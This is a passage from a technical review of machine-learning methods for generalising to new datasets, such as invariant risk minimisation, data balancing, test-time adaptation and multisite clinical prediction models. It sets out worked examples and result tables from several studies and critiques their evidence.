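Dranker and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the strength of the clue and the share of examples it affected. IRM tended to beat ERM only when all three were high. With less data, some runs produced a model that predicted at close to chance even on the training data. A noisy penalty may have favoured a model that always outputs zero, as in Kamath and colleagues' example of sampling error.

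### A 2026 test on clinical notes

The most recent evidence comes from a toolkit for testing what happens when the relation between source and label changes. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, applied it to three text collections, each drawn from two sources. The tasks were to detect drug abuse in clinical notes, predict patients' deaths and recognise hate speech. In training, about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% of those from the other had the positive label, so each of the two rare subgroups made up 10% of the data. In the test they swapped the percentages. They tried 16 random settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the worst-group accuracies after the swap, averaged over five runs:

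| Method | Drug abuse | Deaths | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| DFR | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Undersampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

IRM's two-point gain over ERM is within the variation between runs. The gains from balancing the data are larger and appear in all three collections.

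The difference in label frequencies is a reason to expect this. Tan and colleagues show that a robust model's predictions should not depend on the source once the true label is known. If the penalty treats the two sources as its datasets, this requirement conflicts with IRM's constraint, as it did for hospitals A and B. Undersampling and upsampling remove the conflict before training.

Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on familiar data poorly predicted accuracy after the swap. But for a given model, accuracy fell almost linearly as the test proportions moved away from the training proportions, measured on a logarithmic scale. An engineer can therefore estimate the drop in advance by resampling the validation data in several proportions. The study covers only two sources at a time, one direction of change, and test examples from the same sources as the training data.

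### Building groups that differ

If the available datasets don't expose a spurious relation, an engineer can regroup the data and look for invariance across the new groups. This is called group invariant learning. Dranker and colleagues did this when they sorted sentence pairs by whether a clue pointed to the correct label. An earlier method, EIIL, starts with a reference model that relies on the shortcut and searches for the split that makes the shortcut's relation to the label vary most. This typically gives a majority group, where the shortcut works, and a minority group, where it fails.

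For the 90/10 pool, the ideal split puts all examples with β = 1 in one group and all those with β = −1 in the other. Core-only weights are then the only useful ones with zero penalty, even if the minority was equally rare in both original datasets. The pooled solution's penalty is also much easier to detect, because its squared slope in the minority group is now 0.027, over 300 times as large as when the minority made up 5% of one hospital's examples and 15% of the other's. Even with 100 minority examples, sampling noise adds only about 0.005 to the measured penalty.

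Chen and colleagues show that the split must expose every useful spurious relation and that the labels must have the same frequencies in every group. EIIL's split meets both conditions on Colored MNIST, which has a single two-valued shortcut and balanced labels. It can fail when there are two shortcuts. Suppose one agrees with the label in 90% of the examples and the other in 80%, independently of each other given the label. The reference model's answer follows the stronger shortcut whenever the two disagree, so the split separates the examples where the stronger shortcut is right from those where it is wrong. The weaker shortcut is right 80% of the time in both groups, so it looks invariant and the model trained on these groups keeps using it.

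The condition on labels often fails on real data as well. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's split to MultiNLI, the ratio of examples with the first label to examples with the second was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

Chen and colleagues' method, SCILL, sorts examples into strata by the reference model's prediction, using statistical tests to choose strata within which that prediction gives no further information about the label. It then weights the examples so that every stratum has the same label frequencies, and trains with an invariance penalty such as IRMv1 or V-REx. They prove that this removes the spurious features if the reference model captures them perfectly and if the core and spurious features are independent given the label. In their experiments on images and language inference, SCILL consistently beat EIIL.

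In the earlier pool of 1,000 X-rays, a perfect reference model would predict only from the hospital, so the strata would be the two hospitals. Balancing the labels within each hospital gives the four subgroups equal weight, as reweighting by subgroup does. Some of SCILL's benefit may therefore come from balancing the data rather than from the penalty.

SCILL can make a relation vary even when it is the same in all the original datasets, and its weighting removes the conflict over label frequencies. However, using it requires knowing what the shortcut is, or at least having a model that relies on it. SCILL can't make a subgroup's core features less noisy, and a large network can still memorise the minority examples until the penalty disappears.

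## Whether to discard dataset-specific information when predicting

Even when an invariant method works as intended, its model ignores information that would often have helped. In the two-feature model, if β is 1 for half the pool and 0.5 for the rest, the pooled weights beat the core feature alone at any new hospital where β is above about 0.32, but their accuracy falls to 37% where β is −2.

An engineer who has to guarantee a certain accuracy at every hospital should therefore predict from the core feature alone, since no value of β can reduce the accuracy of that prediction. An engineer who wants the highest average accuracy also has to consider how often the relation reverses. If β is either 1 or −2 at each future hospital, the pooled weights have higher average accuracy when more than about 86% of those hospitals have a β of 1. Much of the disagreement over invariant methods is about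 which of these aims matters and how common reversals are outside artificial benchmarks.

### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

The usual advice for finding relations that hold in other datasets is to predict from the causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this advice on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, voting, diabetes and deaths in hospital. They classified each task's features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set also included features that the outcome might affect in turn and features that plausibly, but not certainly, affect the outcome.

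For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people may change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were effects. The strict sets were often small:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
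| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, on both new and familiar datasets. Models that used the arguably causal features fell in between. When a task's features included clear effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on new data. Eight tasks had enough training datasets to run IRM and risk extrapolation. These methods typically did about as well as standard models restricted to either the causal or the arguably causal features.

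Some of this is unsurprising, because a model using five features can hardly match one using 7,491 unless the other 7,486 are badly misleading. But the causal models also lost at least as much accuracy as the others when they moved to new data, within the margin of error. That is more surprising, because a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. The result for IRM is weaker evidence, since Nastl and Hardt chose settings by accuracy on familiar data, the same rule that hid IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST.

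### Whether the causal features were stable

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that many of the features chosen as causes did not have a stable relation to the outcome. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between datasets, and examined three of the tasks where the causal models had fallen furthest behind. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the causal features, yet their relation to income changed a great deal. The same was true of age in a task about public health insurance. Many features outside both causal sets had a relation to the outcome that barely changed, so a model that used every feature gained reliable predictors.

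They added a simulation in which the outcome is a weighted sum of one causal feature, several "non-causal" features and noise. The model with all the features predicted better when the weights on the non-causal features stayed the same in the test data, and the causal model predicted better when those weights changed sign. As written, though, the simulation generates the outcome from the non-causal features too. It therefore shows that dropping features helps when their weights change sign, which few people doubt, but provides little evidence about causes.

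The reply explains Nastl and Hardt's result more than it refutes it. They had already concluded that real tables of data seldom meet the assumptions of the causal theory, and their own simulations showed that causal features do best only after a strong shift. Their study is good evidence against using expert knowledge to decide which recorded features are causes and then dropping the rest. But neither they nor Machlanski and colleagues trained a model on the real data using only features shown to have a stable relation to the outcome. The shifts in these tasks may also be too mild for unstable features to hurt a model's performance, a weakness that Salaudeen and colleagues found in many benchmarks.

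### Relearning the unstable relation without labels

Both sides of this exchange compare models that are fixed before anyone sees the new dataset. But a hospital that wants to use a model can usually supply X-rays straight away, even if the diagnoses come later. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every dataset. It showed that unlabelled examples, such as these X-rays, can be enough to work out how an unstable feature relates to the label in the new dataset.

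Suppose half the patients at a new hospital are ill. A stable feature points to the right label for 75% of them. An unstable feature, which was usually right in training, is right for only 10%. The method has four steps:

1. Use the stable feature to give each patient a probability of illness, 0.75 if the feature is present and 0.25 if it is absent. These probabilities serve as noisy labels.
2. Fit a second model that predicts the noisy labels from the unstable feature. Among patients who have that feature, the average noisy label is 0.40.
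3. Correct for the errors in the noisy labels. Their average is 0.625 among ill patients and 0.375 among healthy ones. The true share of ill patients among those with the unstable feature is therefore (0.40 − 0.375)/(0.625 − 0.375), or 10%.
4. Add the log-odds from the two features and subtract the log-odds of illness in the whole hospital, which both already include. For a patient with both features, this gives 1.10 − 2.20 − 0 = −1.10, a probability of 25%.

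The method can calculate the averages in step 3 without the true labels, using only the stable probabilities, if those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 75% of the patients with a probability of 0.75 are ill. Without the correction, the second model would estimate the share as 40% and make far too little use of the feature. In simulations with these numbers, the full method was right 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the stable feature alone and 10% for ERM.

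The stable predictor only has to be better than chance, but a weak one requires many more examples. With 100 patients who have the unstable feature, the average in step 2 has a standard error of about 0.02. The division in step 3 multiplies this error by four, so the estimate of 10% could easily be 0% or 20%.

The correction relies on the stable and unstable features being independent within a dataset once the true label is known. Among ill patients, the average noisy label must be the same with or without the unstable feature, and likewise among healthy patients. Eastwood and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose the two features are independent coin flips, and a patient is ill either exactly when both are present or exactly when the stable feature is present and the unstable one is absent. The unlabelled data and the relation between the stable feature and illness are the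 same in both cases, so no method could distinguish them. This method would treat the unstable feature as uninformative, although the two features together determine illness completely.

That error only wastes information, but other errors could mislead. If portable scanners both blur the lungs and leave a visible mark, the stable predictor will make more mistakes on images with the mark. The correction assumes that, among images with the same label, the predictor makes mistakes equally often with and without the mark, so the method would attribute some of these mistakes to a real relation between the mark and the disease.

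The cloudy patch does not meet this definition of stability, so an engineer would have to adjust for the difference in disease rates between hospitals before using the patch to produce noisy labels.

On Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones that retrain a whole network on its own predictions:

| Method | Colour right 90% of the time | Colour uninformative | Colour right 10% of the time |
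|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% |
| ERM, retrained on its own predictions | 90.0% | 50.1% | 9.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| IRM, retrained on its own predictions | 89.4% | 63.5% | 87.2% |
| Stable and unstable features combined | 90.5% | 69.2% | 88.7% |

Retraining ERM on its own predictions makes it rely on colour even more, so it does very badly when the relationship between colour and label has reversed. IRM's predictions are much better to retrain on, but simple retraining loses six points when colour carries no information. The full method gains almost 20 points over IRM when colour is informative in either direction, and loses less than a point when it isn't. These results probably overstate how well all the methods perform, because the researchers used labelled test data to choose the settings.

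The method also worked in a simulation that broke the independence assumption, scoring 89% against IRM's 70%. On PACS, adapting to the new data added 2 to 3 points in each of the four tests. On Camelyon17's tissue images, the method scored 90.3%, against 90.2% for both ERM and IRM. A lower learning rate and earlier stopping had a much larger effect there, raising ERM and IRM from about 70% to 90%. Eastwood and colleagues say they expect their method to help only where enforcing stability helps.

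### Choosing features from the new inputs

A simpler approach uses unlabelled data only to choose which features to include. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) start from the observation that datasets rarely record every cause of the outcome, a likely reason for Nastl and Hardt's result. A feature that isn't a cause can then stand in for an unmeasured cause, as a laboratory result can stand in for a patient's underlying condition.

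In their main example, the outcome is U + C + noise, where C is a recorded cause and U an unrecorded one. A third variable, X, equals U − C + noise and serves as a proxy for U. All the causes and noises are independent with variance 1. The best prediction from C alone is C, with a mean squared error of 2. With both C and X, the best prediction is (3C + X)/2, and the error falls to 1.5. But if X becomes noisier in a new dataset, the same formula does worse. Once the extra noise has variance above 2, C alone predicts better than this formula.

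Their method, called EACS, learns from the training datasets when to drop a feature:

1. Fit one model to the pool for each candidate set of features.
2. Summarise each training dataset's inputs, for example by their spreads and correlations, and measure each model's error on that dataset.
3. Learn a rule that chooses a model, or a weighted average of models, from the summary.
4. Summarise the new dataset's unlabelled inputs and apply the rule.

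EACS can beat a fixed invariant rule when a proxy is reliable in some datasets and not in others, the inputs show which case applies, and the training pool includes some datasets where the proxy failed. If the proxy was reliable in every training dataset, EACS cannot learn when to drop it. With few datasets, few examples and a noisy outcome, it can also do worse than always keeping the proxy.

Sometimes the inputs can't show which case applies. The table gives the errors of the two formulas above when the variance of U, or of the noise in X, rises by 4:

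| New dataset | Variance of X | Error using C alone | Error using C and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unrecorded cause varies more | 7 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Proxy is noisier | 7 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the last two rows, C and X have exactly the same joint distribution, yet the engineer should keep X in one case and discard it in the other. Zuo and Wang point out that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can be right in both. The engineer needs to know something else, such as whether the laboratory has changed its equipment.

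EACS was tested on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with each of 730 days treated as a dataset and a transformed rental count predicted from four weather measurements. Its mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four measurements. Invariant causal prediction accepted no features, so it predicted the same number for every hour and had an error of 47.4. A "contextual" regression, in which every weight can change with the summary of the day, had the lowest error, 30.4.

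That flexibility is risky when a new dataset lies outside the range of the training datasets. In a census task that treated each state as a dataset, both adaptive methods were slightly better than ordinary regression when they learned their own summaries. With a simple fixed summary, the contextual regression's average error almost doubled, mainly because its error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.8 for ordinary regression and 0.9 for EACS. EACS only chooses among or averages models fitted to the whole pool, so an unfamiliar summary can't give it extreme weights.

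### Weighting source models by similarity

EACS shares its fitted models across datasets. Another approach is to keep a separate classifier for each training dataset and weight the classifiers when predicting on a new dataset. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets these weights by comparing the datasets' appearance. LADDER learns two sets of features for each image, one meant to capture content and the other style, such as lighting or habitat. It then trains a classifier on the content features of each training dataset.

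LADDER measures the distance d between a new dataset's distribution of styles and that of each source. It keeps the few nearest sources and averages their classifiers' scores, weighting each in proportion to exp(−d/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Style affects only the weights, so the classifiers can't use it directly to predict an image's label.

This approach relies on datasets that look alike having similar relations between content and label. Jiang and colleagues analyse a case in which each dataset has a position c on a line, and the relation varies with c. A fixed rule is right for one position, whereas LADDER's weighted average in effect estimates the new dataset's position. They prove that LADDER has the lower error if its estimate is sufficiently closer to the true position than the fixed rule's position is. How much closer it must be depends on the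 curvature of the loss.

If the true position is 1.8, the fixed rule is at 1.0 and LADDER's estimate is 1.6, LADDER is four times as close. But if the true position is 1.0, the fixed rule is exactly right and any error in LADDER's estimate makes it worse than the fixed rule. An average of sources also can't fall outside their range. If β is 1 and 0.5 at the source hospitals, no average of the two gives the source feature the negative weight it needs at a hospital where β is −2.

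Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images from new years and on wildlife photographs from new camera locations:

| Method | Satellite images | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 34.6% |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% |
| LADDER with the nearest source only | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% |

On the satellite images, equal weights achieve most of the gain, so it comes almost entirely from the features and the separate classifiers rather than from similarity. On the wildlife photographs, similarity added 17 points. Camera locations differ greatly in which animals are common, so similar habitats probably help partly by indicating which species to expect. The gain doesn't extend to rare species. On macro F1, which counts every species equally, LADDER scored 11.6, about the same as ERM's 11.2 and below the 14.7 of an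 earlier method that also adapts to unlabelled images.

### Antibiotic resistance at four hospitals

Hospital studies published in late 2026 compare some of these choices on patient records. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four American academic medical centres to predict whether an antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. Doctors often have to choose a drug one to three days before laboratory results show whether it will work.

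Models trained only on Stanford data performed unevenly at other hospitals. For urine samples from inpatients, the largest drop shown was for the antibiotic vancomycin, where the AUC fell from 0.838 to 0.738 at another hospital. Models trained on data from all four hospitals, with an indicator for the hospital, had a median AUC of 0.765 across 28 combinations of antibiotic and hospital. Comparing these results doesn't measure the benefit of pooling, because the researchers tested the Stanford models on all patients from the other hospitals but the pooled models on only a subset.

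The pooled models were compared on the same patients, so those comparisons are more informative. Removing the indicator changed the median AUC by less than 0.001. At Mass General Brigham, group DRO with hospitals as the groups had a median AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.720 for plain pooling. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones lowered AUC by about 0.04, far more than removing the indicator or using group DRO did.

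AUC within a hospital is a poor test of a site indicator, though, because an indicator that shifts the log-odds of all that hospital's patients equally doesn't change their ranking. These models were decision trees, which could also have used the indicator to treat other features differently at each hospital, but that evidently didn't improve the AUC. The indicator might still have improved the predicted probabilities.

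All four hospitals were in the pool, and the hospital indicator has no correct value for a patient from any other hospital. If the model has one yes-or-no input per hospital, the engineer can set all of them to "no", but no training patient had that combination. A decision tree that splits only on the Stanford input will treat the new patient like patients from the other three hospitals combined. If the tree also splits on two of those three, it will treat the new patient like one from the remaining hospital.

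A new hospital can supply its own resistance rate instead. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues adjust the log-odds of each prediction by subtracting the log-odds of the training rate and adding those of the local rate. If resistance was 20% in training and is 40% locally, a predicted probability of 30% becomes 53%. The cloudy patch needs the same correction. The correction assumes that the hospitals differ only in how common resistance is, not in what resistant or susceptible infections look like.

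They tested the adjustment by leaving out each hospital in turn. Across 20 combinations of model and hospital, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five combinations where the local resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, it fell from 0.061 to 0.037. The adjustment used the actual resistance rate among the test patients, which a hospital would have to estimate from past records.

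### Dementia and a small labelled sample

With a few labelled patients from a new hospital, we can learn more than how its overall rate differs. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, fitted several kinds of survival model to each hospital's data and to the pooled data, then combined all the predictions in a weighted average. If the new hospital has labelled patients, they choose the weights that work best for those patients. Otherwise, they can only choose weights that work well for the source hospitals.

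Their simulation had four source hospitals, two similar to the new one and two different, but the source data couldn't show which were which. Without any patients from the new hospital, the method did about as well as an ensemble fitted to the pooled data when the hospitals differed little. When they differed most, its error was 0.103, compared with 0.080 for the pooled ensemble.

A small labelled sample reversed the result. With a moderate difference between hospitals and 25 patients from the new hospital, the error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for models trained on those 25 patients alone. With 150 patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008. Adding the same patients to the pooled data barely helped the ensemble trained on it, because thousands of patients from other hospitals outnumbered them.

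Bayly and colleagues then predicted how soon people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia, using records of 1,850 people from ten American research centres. They treated each centre in turn as the new one and gave the method data from up to 100 of that centre's patients. The method eventually outperformed the pooled ensemble at six centres, did about equally well at three and did worse at one. Without local patients, its error at one of the six was higher than the pooled ensemble's (0.147 against about 0.141), but with them it was clearly lower (0.124). Each test set held only about 37 to 74 people, so small differences could be due to chance.

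Bayly and colleagues' results poorly fit their claim that the method worked best at centres with a close match among the sources. Of the centres they cite, centre G had the closest match, but the method helped little there. Centre B was one of the six that improved, despite having the most distant match.
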